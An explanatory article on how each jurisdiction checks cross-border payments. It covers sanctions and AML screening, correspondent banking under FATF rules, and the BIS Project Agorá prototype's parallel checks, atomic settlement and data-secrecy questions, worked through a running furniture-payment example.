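# Per-jurisdiction verification of cross-border automated transactions

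## What it means for each jurisdiction to check a transaction itself

A payment from one country to another falls under the law of both, and often under the law of a third. Suppose a furniture retailer in Germany owes a manufacturer in Malaysia 50,000 US dollars. Their banks hold no accounts with each other, so the German bank sends the money through a New York bank where both keep dollars. The German bank has to apply European Union sanctions, the New York bank has to apply US sanctions, and the Malaysian bank has to follow Malaysia's rules, including those on foreign currency. If any of the three banks refuses the payment, the manufacturer doesn't get the money.

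In per-jurisdiction verification, each jurisdiction concerned checks a transaction under its own law before accepting it. A jurisdiction here means a state, or a union such as the EU, with the power to make and enforce law over the transaction. The pattern appears in several fields, but the term is not established in any of them. Banks already work this way in correspondent banking, where they hold accounts with one another. Some newer versions exist only as prototypes, including the shared payment platform in *Project Agorá* (2026), a report from the Bank for International Settlements.

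The checks are mostly of a few kinds. In sanctions screening, a bank compares the parties to a payment with official lists of people and firms it may not deal with. Rules against money laundering and the financing of terrorism (AML/CFT) require it to know its customers and report suspicious dealings. Some countries add capital flow measures, which are limits, approvals or reporting duties on money entering or leaving. Commercial banks that the Bank for International Settlements consulted for *Streamlining cross-border transaction compliance* (2024) named sanctions checks and capital flow measures as their most complex obligations.

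Checking a payment in each jurisdiction takes time. According to Swift's *Unlocking last mile speed in cross-border payments* (2026), 75% of payments on its network, which carries payment messages between banks, reach the recipient's bank within ten minutes, but about 80% of total processing time comes after that. Swift attributes this delay to regulatory requirements, financial-crime checks, currency conditions, data standards and domestic payment systems, so the 80% figure covers more than legal checks. In 2020, the G20 launched a programme to speed up cross-border payments, with targets mostly set for the end of 2027. The Financial Stability Board, which monitors the programme, reported in *G20 Roadmap for Cross-border Payments* (2025) that global performance had improved only slightly since 2023 and was unlikely to improve enough in time.

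### Three other designs

States could divide the work differently. The alternatives vary in whose rules apply and in who does the checking.

| Design | Whose rules apply | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| Per-jurisdiction verification | Each jurisdiction's own | Each jurisdiction, or the firms it supervises |
| Harmonised law | One common set | Left open: one jurisdiction or all of them |
| Central verifier | A common set, or every jurisdiction's rules held in one place | One body for everybody |
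| Mutual recognition | The home jurisdiction's, once the others judge them good enough | The home jurisdiction |

Harmonised law has a limited effect because states with the same rules can still check transactions separately and reach different answers. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) already sets the international AML/CFT standards, but its industry survey, *Cross Border Payments*, found that uneven implementation raises costs, slows payments and hinders effective sanctions screening.

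A central verifier would remove the repetition. No such body exists for payments, and BIS notes that there is no global supervisory mechanism. Building the computer system would probably be easier than persuading each state to treat the verifier's result as binding when its own officials would have reached a different one.

Mutual recognition is the alternative with the longest record. Jurisdictions agree to accept one another's checks instead of repeating them, often relying on an attestation, a signed statement that a check was done and what it found. The EU's eIDAS regulation does this for certain electronic signatures. The best general account of the choice is from IOSCO (2015), the international body of securities regulators, which sorted its members' methods into three. National treatment puts a foreign firm under the same rules as a domestic one, however good the supervision in its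 home country, and is the closest of the three to per-jurisdiction verification. Recognition depends on an assessment of the foreign regime, usually by its outcomes rather than rule by rule. Passporting lets firms operate across several jurisdictions under common rules, and may need a treaty as well as closely aligned law.

These methods govern firms and securities offers, not single payments, but payments involve the same trade-off. Australia and New Zealand have recognised each other's securities offers since 2008, so an issuer can use one disclosure document in both countries. By November 2013 there had been 1,035 Australian offers into New Zealand and 80 the other way. Australia's regulator surveyed ten participating firms, and some that could quantify their savings estimated them at 55% to 95%. The sample is small and covers only firms that had chosen to take part, and the two countries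 are unusually close. Recognition also creates work for the host regulator, which has to assess the foreign regime first and may have to reassess it as the law changes. Where states have agreed on nothing, they check again by default, and the remaining tools, as IOSCO observes of passporting, are national treatment and varying degrees of recognition.

### The acceptance rule

An acceptance rule determines which checks must pass before a transaction takes effect. For per-jurisdiction verification it is:

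Accept x only if V_j(x, e_j) = pass for every j in J(x).

Here x is the transaction and J(x) is the set of jurisdictions concerned. V_j is the check under the law of jurisdiction j, and e_j is the evidence that j's checker sees. For the furniture payment, J(x) contains the EU, the United States and Malaysia. V_US includes a comparison with the American sanctions lists, and e_US is whatever information the bank in New York receives in the payment message. Under the rule, passing every legal check is necessary but not sufficient, since a payment can still fail because the account is empty. A pending check does not count as a pass, so a delay blocks the transaction while it lasts, just as a refusal would.

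The rule is less settled than the notation makes it look. Lawyers can argue over each of its three parts, and J(x) is the most contentious because nobody keeps an official list of the states that a transaction concerns. The *Restatement (Fourth)*, a summary of American foreign-relations law by the American Law Institute, accepts several grounds on which a state may make law, including conduct within its territory and conduct elsewhere that has a substantial effect there (both reproduced in H2O's *Territorial Principle*). All the grounds require a "genuine connection" between the state and what it regulates. In *The Restatement and the Law of Jurisdiction*, the international lawyer Ryngaert (2021) asks whether clearing a dollar payment through American bank accounts is enough of a connection, and has argued elsewhere that it is not. If Ryngaert is right, the United States does not belong in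 J(x) for the furniture payment unless something else connects it to the deal.

International law has no agreed rule for removing the less concerned states from the list, though one would help. The 1987 edition of the *Restatement* treated restraint as binding custom where applying a state's law would be unreasonable given other states' interests. The 2018 edition reduced this to a way of interpreting American statutes. Ryngaert agrees that too few states follow the practice for it to count as custom, though general principles such as proportionality and non-intervention may still provide some of the same restraint. Since each state judges for itself whether a transaction concerns it, J(x) is more likely to grow than to shrink.

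The check V_j is open to dispute because, in banking, the state seldom carries it out. Under the present model, according to BIS, financial institutions interpret and apply official measures themselves, so two banks in the same city can read the same rule differently. Whether a customer's behaviour is suspicious, for example, is a matter of judgement. A numerical rule, such as a threshold above which a transfer needs approval, leaves little room for disagreement, and BIS largely confined its own experiment in automated checking to rules that a computer can apply in that way.

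The evidence e_j differs from one checker to another. The German bank knows the retailer, the Malaysian bank knows the manufacturer, and the bank in New York may know only their names and addresses. Data protection law limits what the banks may share. BIS reports that banks nevertheless tend to collect more information than they need because they fear penalties. Because their evidence differs, two banks can disagree about a payment even if each has judged its own evidence correctly.

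### Making law and enforcing it

The dispute over J(x) is about only one kind of power. International lawyers distinguish a state's power to make law for conduct from its power to compel obedience, and many add a third, the power of its courts to decide cases. The power to compel obedience is much more closely tied to territory than the power to make law.

The classic authority is the *Lotus* judgment of 1927, reproduced by WorldCourts. Turkey had prosecuted a French officer after a French ship and a Turkish ship collided on the high seas. The Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory unless some rule permits it. But within its own territory, a state has "a wide measure of discretion" to apply its laws to things done abroad, unless a specific rule prohibits it. The *Restatement* is stricter because it requires a genuine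 connection. The law on enforcement has changed less. A 2006 survey by the United Nations secretariat for the International Law Commission concluded that a state's organs may not perform their functions in another state without its consent. It added that a state cannot validly enforce a law that it had no authority to make.

For the furniture payment, this means that American legislators may write a rule that covers the German retailer, but American officials may not enter its offices to inspect the books. They can fine the bank in New York, so the American check takes place there. More generally, per-jurisdiction verification tends to take place at whichever firm a state can enforce its rules against. A state may therefore claim authority over a transaction that it cannot stop. If the retailer paid in euros through accounts in Frankfurt, for example, the American check could drop out even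 if the United States still claimed authority over the deal.

### The cost of requiring every check to pass

Under the acceptance rule, a single refusal stops a transaction, so wrongful refusals accumulate across checkers. Suppose five checkers examine a lawful payment and each wrongly stops 2% of such payments, independently of the others. The chance that all five let it through is 0.98^5, or about 90.4%, so together they stop about 9.6% of lawful payments, nearly five times the error rate of any one checker. With three checkers, as in the furniture payment, the figure is 5.9%. If the other jurisdictions accepted one country's check, it would be 2%, but they would all depend on that check.

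The 2% is an assumption chosen for the arithmetic, and real rates are hard to find. False stops are a well-documented and serious problem, at least for instant payments in Europe. A European Commission impact assessment, available on the Council of the EU's site, listed a high rate of payments rejected on false hits among the causes of problems with instant payments. EU lawmakers later wrote that "the large majority" of flagged transactions turn out not to involve anyone under sanctions, as quoted in JD Supra's *The Instant Payment Regulation and EU restricted party screening*. That majority is a share of flagged transactions, whereas the 2% is a share of lawful payments. If one payment in 100,000 involves a listed person, a filter that wrongly flags 2% of the rest raises about 2,000 false alarms for that one payment, so nearly every alarm is false even though 98% of lawful payments go through.

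Treating the checks as independent is also an assumption, and probably a poor one. Swift gives the example of the word "Cuba" in a field that combines the recipient's name and street address. A filter looking for the country may stop the payment, and the next bank's filter may well do the same because it reads the same field. Tom Scampion, who runs a company that sells screening services and so has an interest in the matter, says banks along a chain duplicate effort by checking the same lists and often get the same false positives.

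If the five checkers all err on exactly the same payments, the total falls from 9.6% back to 2%. If their errors never overlap, it rises to 10%, so independence is already close to the worst case. Correlation therefore lowers the number of false stops, but the remaining ones fall repeatedly on the same people. A customer whose street or surname trips one filter will trip the next, and changing banks may not help.

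Using the same filter and data also weakens the case for repeating the check. If five banks each miss one in ten payments involving the same listed person, and their errors are independent, one such payment in 100,000 gets past all five. If they all use the same filter on the same data, one in ten does. Repetition is most useful where the checkers see different evidence or apply different law. But when they apply different law, a later bank won't correct an earlier bank's mistake, because it is looking for something else.

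### Automated transactions and the questions to ask

This applies even when no person triggers the transaction. UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission on trade law, defines an automated system as a computer system that can act without a natural person having to review or intervene. Its 2024 model law covers contracts made with artificial intelligence as well as dealings between machines (UN Information Service, 2024). An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as ordering or paying, with little or no human approval of each step. Its principal is the person or firm it acts for.

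An agent mainly complicates the evidence needed to apply the acceptance rule. Sanctions lists name people, firms and other parties, so a checker that learns only which software sent an order has little to compare with the list and needs to know who the principal is. UNCITRAL's *Model Law on Automated Contracting* has an article on attribution, which deals with who is treated as having taken an automated system's action. But the model law concerns contracts, binds nobody until a state enacts it, and does not settle what a bank in New York must know about a buyer in Germany.

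Designs for checking transactions across borders can look alike on paper and differ a good deal in operation. Six questions bring the differences out:

1. What does the checker examine: the parties, the goods, the purpose of the payment, or the authority of whoever gave the order?
2. Under whose law does it do so, and who decided that this jurisdiction was concerned?
3. What evidence does it see, and does it see the facts themselves or only someone else's attestation?
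4. Does the check come before or after the act becomes final? Pre-validation means completing the checks before a payment or shipment starts. Settlement finality is the point after which nobody can undo a payment, even if a party becomes insolvent. A check that comes later can still lead to a fine, but it cannot stop the money.
5. What does a failure trigger: a refusal, a freeze, a request for more information, or a report to the authorities?
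6. Who is liable for a wrong check? For instant payments in euros, EU law gives part of an answer, as Mondaq's *New EU regulation making euro instant payments available has been published* reports. A provider that fails to carry out the required screening must compensate the other providers in the transaction for penalties they incur as a result. That covers the check nobody made. A customer whose lawful payment a filter stopped has suffered a different loss, and needs a different rule to recover it.

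## Correspondent banking, where every bank checks again

Correspondent banking is still the main channel for cross-border payments, which totaled $195 trillion in 2024, according to the BIS. It is probably also the largest working example of per-jurisdiction verification, though nobody planned it as one.

Adding a fourth bank to the furniture payment shows how the checks multiply. Suppose the retailer's bank is too small to hold an account in New York, so it keeps its dollars with a larger bank in Frankfurt, which keeps dollars with a bank in New York. The manufacturer's bank in Malaysia also has an account at that New York bank. The payment now passes through four banks but still only three jurisdictions.

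### Accounts and messages

Each bank changes balances in its own books and instructs the next bank to do the same, so no dollars physically travel. An account that a bank holds at another bank is its nostro, from the Italian for "ours". The bank that provides the account is the correspondent, and the bank that uses it is the respondent. The Frankfurt bank is therefore a correspondent to the retailer's bank and a respondent of the New York bank.

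| Bank | Change in its books | Whom it knows directly | Main checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer's bank, Germany | Debits the retailer | The retailer | Retailer's identity, EU sanctions, complete payment data |
| Frankfurt bank | Debits the retailer's bank | The retailer's bank | EU sanctions, missing data |
| New York bank | Debits the Frankfurt bank, credits the Malaysian bank | Both of those banks | US sanctions, missing data |
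| Malaysian bank | Credits the manufacturer | The manufacturer | Manufacturer's identity, Malaysian sanctions and currency rules, missing data |

The instructions usually travel over Swift's network. In the serial method, each bank passes the message to the next, so the message and the money take the same route. In a cover payment, the Frankfurt bank sends the payment details directly to the Malaysian bank and moves the dollars separately through New York. FATF's *Draft Recommendation 16 Guidance for consultation* applies the same data requirements to both methods. Without these requirements, the New York bank would see only a transfer between two banks, with no customer names to screen.

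Net settlement is an exception. Two money transfer firms in different countries may add up what their customers have sent each way and settle only the difference through a bank in a third country. The firms must still exchange full data on every customer payment, but the bank receives none of it and has no duty under FATF's payment rule to ask for it. The draft guidance tells supervisors to watch for firms that misuse this arrangement to make payments for customers.

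### The rules behind the checks

FATF's Recommendations bind banks only after countries write them into their own law, so the four banks have similar duties under three different sets of national or EU rules. Recommendation 16 covers the data that must travel with a payment. The bank that takes the customer's order must include the required details of both parties, but has to verify only those of its own customer. Banks in the middle must pass the data on unaltered and take reasonable steps to notice gaps. The last bank must also look for gaps and verify the recipient's identity if nobody has already done so.

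Much of this predates FATF's June 2025 revision of the rule. The earlier text, reproduced in CFATF's *Recommendation 16*, already barred the first bank from sending a transfer without the required data. For payments between individuals above 1,000 US dollars or euros, the revision set a standard list of name, address and date of birth (FATF, 2025). For a company, the bank adds an official identifier, where one exists, instead of a date of birth. The last bank will also have to check for misdirected payments, for instance by comparing the name in the message with the name on the account.

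The changes are due by the end of 2030. This lead time is unusual, since CGAP's *The FATF's Revised Travel Rule* points out that FATF's changes normally take effect at once. Mayer Brown's *FATF Revises AML Standards For Certain Funds Transfers* (2025) notes that each jurisdiction must still adopt the revision. Large international banks doubt that everyone will be ready together. The Wolfsberg Group's *Wolfsberg Response to FATF R.16 Consultation* (2026) argued that the slowest system in a payment chain can set the pace for the whole chain, and asked FATF to endorse a phased start. FATF (2026) published its draft guidance in June and stopped taking comments in August. During the changeover, a payment may leave a country under the old data rules and reach a bank under the new ones, which will then find fields missing.

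The revised Recommendation 16 makes clear that it does not prescribe whether or how banks should compare payment data with sanctions lists, although many banks had read it as requiring them to screen every payment in real time. According to FATF, national regulation and industry practice determine how screening is done and whether it is needed. The underlying duty comes from Recommendations 6 and 7, which require freezing listed parties' assets without delay and making no funds available to them. Much of the repeated screening is therefore a choice by states and banks, which could choose differently and still comply with the FATF standards.

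Recommendation 13 of the FATF (2012) standards governs the relationship between a correspondent bank and the foreign bank it serves. Before opening an account, the correspondent must understand the foreign bank's business, look into its reputation and the quality of its supervision, assess its controls against money laundering, and get approval from senior managers. The two banks must also be clear about which is responsible for what. Shell banks, which have no physical presence where they are licensed and belong to no supervised group, may not have correspondent accounts.

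The New York bank does not have to investigate the retailer, according to FATF's 2016 guidance on correspondent banking. At the time, banks were closing accounts partly because they feared having to know their customers' customers.

Many banks collect the information Recommendation 13 requires with the same form, the Wolfsberg Correspondent Banking Due Diligence Questionnaire. It covers a bank's ownership, its products, where it does business, and how it identifies customers, screens payments, trains staff and audits its own controls. A respondent can fill it in once, have senior officers sign it, and give it to all its correspondents. The signed questionnaire is a kind of attestation about the bank's controls in general, and it doesn't cover any particular payment. Because the bank is describing itself, each correspondent still has to decide whether to believe the answers.

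### Why a later bank does not rely on an earlier check

Under these rules, the New York bank relies on the retailer's bank to have identified the retailer, because it judged the Frankfurt bank's controls when it opened the account. It screens the payment again itself rather than relying on either German bank to have done so.

Banks repeat the check mainly because the law differs between jurisdictions. A manufacturer that isn't on the EU's list may be on the American one. Lists also change, so a name that was clear when the retailer placed the order may not be clear a day later. The New York bank may not learn what the earlier banks did, since Recommendation 16 requires data about the parties to travel with the payment but not the results of any screening. Even if the bank received a signed result from Frankfurt, American authorities would hold it responsible for moving the money, and the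 penalties can be large.

These reasons are weaker for the Frankfurt bank, which compares the same names with the same EU lists as the retailer's bank did. It checks again because EU sanctions bind each bank in the EU separately. The number of checks in correspondent banking therefore depends on the number of banks, while the acceptance rule requires only one check per jurisdiction. If each bank independently stops 2% of lawful payments by mistake, as in the earlier arithmetic, the fourth bank raises the share stopped from 5.9% to 7.8% without applying any additional law.

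### What happens when a check fails

When a payment fails a check, the bank usually pauses it first. FATF does not want banks to reject every incomplete payment automatically, and its draft guidance gives them some discretion over missing data. A bank may let a payment through if a computer system has merely cut off part of a long name and the customer is low-risk. It may suspend the payment and ask about the missing data if the gap is worrying but an explanation could resolve it. It may reject the payment if the sending bank keeps leaving out data without a good reason.

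The question goes back along the chain as a request for information. The New York bank asks the Frankfurt bank, which asks the retailer's bank, which asks the retailer, and the answer returns the same way. Settling one doubt therefore takes six messages, and BIS reports that finding the right contact can be difficult. National law may also obstruct the exchange. An FSB survey, covered in 日本時事新聞's *海外送金の費用、3年でほぼ変わらず FSBがG20目標の2026年進捗報告* (2026), found that 39 jurisdictions, or 48% of those that answered, required firms to store data domestically, up from 23, or 31%, a year earlier. Eight of the 39 said they had no legal means of sending the data abroad.

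If the bank is not satisfied with the answer, it may refuse the payment or freeze it. Customers can confuse the two because the manufacturer isn't paid in either case, but refusing and freezing are legally different.

When a bank rejects a payment, it declines to carry it out. The money goes back to the retailer, perhaps less fees, and the retailer can look for another lawful way to pay. The bank may be following its own risk policy, as with the missing data, or the law may forbid the deal even though no listed party has an interest in the money. American sanctions do this, for example, when two unlisted companies trade goods bound for a territory under embargo.

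A bank must freeze a payment, which means keeping the money, when a listed party has an interest in it. Returning the money would break the law. In the United States, where freezing is officially called blocking, the bank must put the funds in a separate interest-bearing account and report them to the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control within ten business days. The state does not take ownership of the money, but nobody may use it without the office's permission. American banks must also report payments they reject because of sanctions within ten business days, but they don't keep those funds.

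Suppose the manufacturer is on the American list but not the EU's. The New York bank must freeze the 50,000 dollars, even though the retailer has broken no European law. To get the money back, the retailer has to ask an American office for a licence, even if it cancels the order. Meanwhile, it may still owe the manufacturer for the furniture.

A bank may also suspect money laundering without finding anyone on a list. It then reports its suspicion to the authorities of its own country, and laws against tipping off may forbid it to tell the customer. The retailer may see only an unexplained delay.

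### Delay and the loss of correspondents

According to FSB figures reported by 日本時事新聞, 57% of wholesale payments reached the recipient's account within an hour in 2026, up from 53.8% in 2023. The target is 75% by the end of 2027. Swift attributed the gain partly to better data after cross-border messages moved to ISO 20022 in November 2025. This standard format can give each item, such as a town or a country, its own field. Newer payment systems and less manual work also helped.

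The averages combine regions with very different speeds. In North America, 74.2% of arriving payments were credited within an hour, compared with 28.8% in Asia and the Pacific and 26% in Africa. Swift's figures showed that most of the processing time comes after a payment has reached the last bank.

Legal checks cause only part of the delay. When the retailer pays at three on a winter afternoon, it is nine in the morning in New York and ten at night in Kuala Lumpur. If the Malaysian bank processes payments only during the day, the manufacturer will wait until the next working day, however fast the screening is. The BIS lists mismatched opening hours among the main problems, along with false matches in sanctions screening and each bank having to wait for the previous one to finish. Project Agorá tries to remove that last problem by letting banks check in parallel.

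The cost of checking also affects which banks keep their correspondent accounts. Much of what a correspondent spends on a respondent is the same whether that bank sends a hundred payments a year or a million. As an invented example, if reviewing and monitoring one respondent cost 50,000 dollars a year, and the correspondent earned ten dollars on each payment, it would need 5,000 payments a year to break even. This is why small banks in small economies are the most likely to lose their accounts.

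Rice, von Peter and Boar, in the BIS Quarterly Review of March 2020, found that the number of active correspondent banks fell by about a fifth between 2011 and 2018, while the value of payments grew. Banks withdrew more from countries with weak governance and poor controls on illicit finance. The rules are partly meant to have this effect, since a correspondent that finds bad controls is supposed to be wary. BIS's *Project Mandala* (2024) attributes the reduction in correspondents to the high cost of compliance, and adds that consumers now face less competition and higher fees.

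For this it cites Borchert and colleagues (2024), who also measured the effect on trade. They followed exporting firms in emerging Europe whose banks had lost correspondents as authorities enforced financial-crime rules more strictly. The firms exported less, made up only part of the loss by selling more at home, and ended with lower revenue and fewer employees. This is good evidence that losing a correspondent hurts firms that may have done nothing wrong. It is weaker evidence against repeated screening, because a correspondent may leave over low profits or a respondent's poor controls, and would then have left even if each payment had been screened only once.

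### Whether the repetition is worth it

The case for repeating checks rests on distrust, which is partly justified. The retailer's bank earns fees from the retailer and may be careless or even complicit. The New York bank has no direct tie to the retailer and may catch what the first bank missed, if it doesn't make the same errors. Giving each bank its own duty to check also makes responsibility clear. If a listed party gets paid, each supervisor can ask its own bank what it did, and the bank can't simply answer that somebody abroad approved the payment. With a single check, three of the four banks would depend on a bank their own supervisors might have no power over.

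But even after four checks on the same names, no bank has a view of the whole payment. Under FATF's standards, a money transfer firm that controls both ends of a transfer must consider what it knows about both the sender and the recipient when deciding whether to report a suspicion, and must file the report in any country affected. Recommendation 16 does not require the banks in a correspondent chain to combine what they know in this way. A retailer in Germany and a manufacturer in Malaysia may each look ordinary to their own bank but suspicious as a pair, and neither bank can recognise this alone.

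Extra checks can also defeat their purpose. FATF's draft warns that going beyond what Recommendation 16 requires may raise costs and shut people out of financial services without making the controls more effective. People who lose access to banks may turn to cash or informal transfers, which are harder to check.

The Frankfurt bank's screening is the easiest of the four checks to drop. It applies the same law to the same data as the check before it, and the EU could let the bank rely on that earlier result without any other state's agreement. Dropping the New York check would be much harder, since the United States would have to accept the EU's sanctions decisions in place of its own.

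## Project Agorá, where banks check in parallel before money moves

Project Agorá would keep even the Frankfurt bank's check, but on its prototype platform the banks in a payment chain check at the same time instead of one after another. No money moves until all of them have approved the payment. BIS and the Institute of International Finance, an association of financial firms, launched the project in April 2024 and reported on the prototype in May 2026.

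More than 40 financial firms took part, along with seven central banks: those of England, Japan, Korea, Mexico and Switzerland, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, and the Banque de France, which represented the central banks of the euro area (the Eurosystem). The Bank of Canada is joining for the next phase, according to Payment Expert (2026). The platform is for payments between financial institutions and companies, and individuals cannot use it.

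Malaysia is not in the project, so from here on the example uses a furniture manufacturer in Korea whose bank keeps dollars at the same New York bank. The payment still involves four banks and three jurisdictions.

### One shared ledger and one for each jurisdiction

Agorá uses tokenised money, meaning that banks record balances on a ledger that is shared by several institutions and can be updated by programs called smart contracts. BIS concluded that this does not change the money's legal nature. A deposit at the New York bank is still a debt that the bank owes its depositor, and the token records that debt.

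In the prototype, commercial bank deposits are on a single "unifying" ledger. Reserves, the money that commercial banks hold at a central bank, are on a separate ledger for each jurisdiction. Each central bank controls the smart contract for its own reserves and decides who may move them and under what conditions. A commercial bank can hold tokenised reserves only where it already has an account with the central bank.

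The furniture payment would not need reserves, because the New York bank only has to move 50,000 dollars from the Frankfurt bank's account to the Korean bank's. If the Korean bank kept its dollars at a second New York bank, the two New York banks could settle in reserves at the Federal Reserve. The payment would then also use the American ledger, and a fifth bank would have to check it.

A smart contract on the unifying ledger, called the payment coordinator, tracks each payment and moves it to the next stage when the banks have sent the required signed results. Central banks do not take part in checking payments. They can enforce policy through the rules of their own ledgers, but those rules don't apply to a payment that uses only commercial bank deposits. For the furniture payment, each state would have to rely on the banks it supervises, as it does today. The project has not decided who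 would run the unifying ledger, a question that has mattered for mBridge, another platform shared by central banks.

### The five stages of a payment

1. Confirmation of payee. The retailer's bank asks the Korean bank whether the manufacturer's details match an account there. If they don't, the payment ends.
2. Path discovery. If the retailer's bank doesn't know a complete route, the banks search for one. Each bank privately chooses the next, and they can back up and try again if a route leads nowhere. The retailer's bank checks the finished path before submitting it.
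3. Validation. Each commercial bank on the path runs its legal and risk checks in its own systems and reports the results. If the payment involves a currency conversion, a designated bank sets the amount. Every bank then confirms that it is ready, for example that it has enough money available.
4. Locking. The banks reserve the balances they need, so that nobody can spend them elsewhere, and give smart contracts temporary authority to move them for this payment only.
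5. Settlement. Once all the banks have signed, the smart contracts change the balances.

In the first three stages, the banks exchange only information. In a serial payment today, the Korean bank may find a problem after the dollars have reached New York. On Agorá it would find the problem before any bank had committed money.

Path discovery also affects whose law applies. In an example from BIS, a Swiss drug company has to pay a Korean supplier in won, but its bank knows of no route. The search finds one through a bank in Frankfurt, with the euro as an intermediate currency. This route adds the EU to J(x), because the Frankfurt bank has to apply EU sanctions to a payment between Switzerland and Korea. A different route might leave the EU out. Banks would choose paths mainly based on their accounts, liquidity and internal policies, but their choice would also determine which states can check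 the payment.

### Three flags from each bank

In validation, each bank returns three results, or flags, and each flag is either pass or fail. One is for sanctions. Another covers AML/CFT, the customer's identity and fraud together. The last is for "other" checks, such as Korea's rules on capital flows. The condition for going ahead is:

Proceed with x only if f(b, c) = pass for every bank b in B(x) and every category c.

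Here B(x) is the set of commercial banks on the path, and f(b, c) is the flag that bank b returns for category c. The furniture payment needs twelve passes, three from each of four banks. The payment stops if any flag is a fail or doesn't arrive in time.

This is close to the acceptance rule for per-jurisdiction verification, except that it counts banks instead of jurisdictions. Both German banks still have to screen the payment under the same EU law. If a state considers itself concerned but has no bank on the path, nobody has to return a flag under its law.

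The platform does no checks itself and doesn't specify what information a bank must use, so two banks can return the same pass after very different amounts of work. Each flag is an attestation with no supporting evidence, so the coordinator can establish that the Frankfurt bank signed it but not that the bank screened anyone. Project Mandala, by contrast, tries to produce proofs of compliance.

Checking in parallel saves the most time when the banks are about equally slow. If each of the four banks needs ten minutes, the checks take 40 minutes in sequence and ten in parallel. If three need one minute each and the New York bank needs an hour, checking in parallel only cuts the total from 63 minutes to 60.

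Parallel checking does not reduce false alarms. At the error rate assumed earlier, the four banks would still stop 7.8% of lawful payments. A bank with a question can ask another bank for more information and run its check again, but it has to return a definite pass or fail within the time limit. A question that would only delay a payment today could therefore make it fail on Agorá, though the retailer would still have its money and could try again.

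### All balances change or none do

The furniture payment requires all four banks to change their books. If only some of them did, the retailer could have paid while the manufacturer received nothing. Atomic settlement prevents this because either all the balances change or none do.

Agorá achieves this by locking the banks' balances before any money moves. If the Frankfurt bank can't reserve its 50,000 dollars, the coordinator cancels the payment and the other banks get their locked balances back. If every bank locks its balance and signs, the coordinator issues a single instruction, called the atomic settlement trigger, after which every change must go through. The same method can link two payments in different currencies, so that a bank selling pounds for dollars cannot hand over the pounds without receiving the dollars.

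The ECB describes atomic settlement as "simultaneous and indivisible". BIS claims only that settlement in the prototype is indivisible. The unifying ledger may update before the jurisdictional ledgers, which may update at different times. The gap may be short, but it matters if a bank becomes insolvent during it.

Atomic settlement also does nothing about a mistaken pass. If all four banks overlook a listed party, the payment goes through in full.

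### The test with real money

Twenty-eight financial institutions and central banks used the platform to move real money in July 2026. BIS reports that they completed 30 transactions in 17 scenarios, for a total of about 800,000 Swiss francs. Transactions ranged from 9,000 to 125,000 francs, and 13 of the scenarios used a single currency. Deutsche Bank (2026) describes one transaction in which it was the intermediary for a 10,000-euro payment between Lloyds and CaixaBank, and the Eurosystem acted as clearing agent.

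The average time from initiation to settlement was about 80 seconds. That probably includes little of the checking, because the banks completed their compliance checks before submitting the payment instructions. For payments with a currency conversion, a person also confirmed the amount beforehand. This figure is good evidence that the platform can lock and settle quickly, but it isn't comparable with delivery times for ordinary payments, which include screening.

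The platform was not integrated with the central banks' settlement systems or with the core systems in which commercial banks keep customer accounts, so staff made the connection by hand. Banks typically paid money into a dedicated account at the central bank, which then issued tokens on the platform. People also approved requests to turn tokens back into ordinary balances. SIX, which runs the Swiss stock exchange, coordinated every transaction from a detailed script during set hours. About 250 people took part, or more than eight for each transaction.

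The Federal Reserve Bank of New York and the Bank of Mexico were not among the five central banks in the test. Since only a central bank can issue its own tokenised reserves, the dollar transactions presumably used commercial bank deposits alone.

Before July, banks had tested the prototype with simulated payments, including some with failed checks, requests for information and missed deadlines. BIS did not test it under heavy traffic, cyberattacks or breakdowns. It also left out reviews that last hours or days, and assumed that banks would finish their checks within the time allowed. Leaving out long reviews is probably the most important omission for compliance, because the payments that now face long delays are often the ones that someone has to investigate. A longer time limit would accommodate more of these reviews, but BIS left that and other ways of handling them for later.

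### Bank secrecy and tipping off

In its legal analysis, the BIS found no direct conflict between the prototype and existing law in the seven participating jurisdictions. The analysis is not a legal opinion, and several of its answers depend on a rulebook that does not exist yet or on what regulators decide.

The banks involved in a payment can see one another's flags. In several of the jurisdictions, secrecy or data protection rules may cover even a bare "fail" if the bank receiving it can work out which customer it concerns. The Frankfurt bank often could, because the payment data includes the retailer's name. Some of these rules protect companies as well as individuals. Confirmation of payee raises a similar problem, because a match reveals that the manufacturer has an account at the Korean bank.

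The proposed solution is for banks to get their customers' consent, if necessary by changing their account agreements. The rulebook could make this a condition of joining. Consent should deal with secrecy rules, which exist for the customer's benefit, but it doesn't address the law against tipping off, which protects investigations, sometimes from the same customer who is asked to consent.

Tipping off means revealing that a bank has reported a suspicion to the authorities or intends to. BIS gives three reasons why a fail may not do this. The bank returns the fail before investigating whether the payment needs a report, may have failed the payment under its own internal policy, and gives no explanation with the flag. BIS does not rule out the risk, though, and some participants think that a fail for AML/CFT, identity or fraud could indicate a report. The timing argument is also weaker if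 the bank has already asked for more information, since its fail then follows at least some investigation.

An invented example shows why both views are reasonable. Suppose the Korean bank reports one payment in 10,000 as suspicious and returns a fail in the AML/CFT category for 1% of payments, including all those it reports. When another bank sees a fail, the chance that a report will follow rises a hundredfold, from 0.01% to 1%, yet 99 fails in 100 lead to no report. If the Korean bank improves its filter and fails only two payments in 10,000, half of its fails lead to a report, so better screening makes each fail much more revealing.

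Each bank would have to decide whether it was comfortable sending the flags, and regulators might have to confirm that the method was lawful. The rulebook could also require banks to use fails so that a fail does not suggest a report. A simpler precaution would be to share one combined flag, since any fail ends the payment. A fail might then equally mean a sanctions match or a missing approval under Korea's currency rules, but the other banks would have less idea of what to fix.

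### Freezing money that has not moved

Today, if the manufacturer is on the American sanctions list, the New York bank must freeze the $50,000 when it arrives. On Agorá, the bank's check would fail before anyone locked any money. The manufacturer would get nothing, but the retailer would keep its $50,000, and the New York bank would have no payment to freeze.

An honest retailer would be much better off on Agorá, but a sanctions authority might be less pleased. Today, a front company acting for a listed party risks losing its money if a bank catches the payment. On Agorá, the payment could fail without the company losing anything, and the company could then try another path.

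BIS has no solution to this yet and says only that how duties such as freezing apply may need further consideration. Regulators would have to decide whether a bank that has seen only a proposed payment has anything to freeze, and whether it must report a failed check in the same way as a rejected payment.

### Where banks may keep their data

None of the seven jurisdictions requires banks to keep all account and payment data at home, but their rules differ.

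| Jurisdiction | Main rule in the Agorá analysis |
|---|---|
| Korea | Financial institutions may not store personal credit information or unique identification data abroad |
| Mexico | Banks may store data abroad, but must always keep certain internal data, transaction logs and accounting records in Mexico |
| Switzerland | Banks must always be able to reach outsourced data from Switzerland, for example through an updated backup there |
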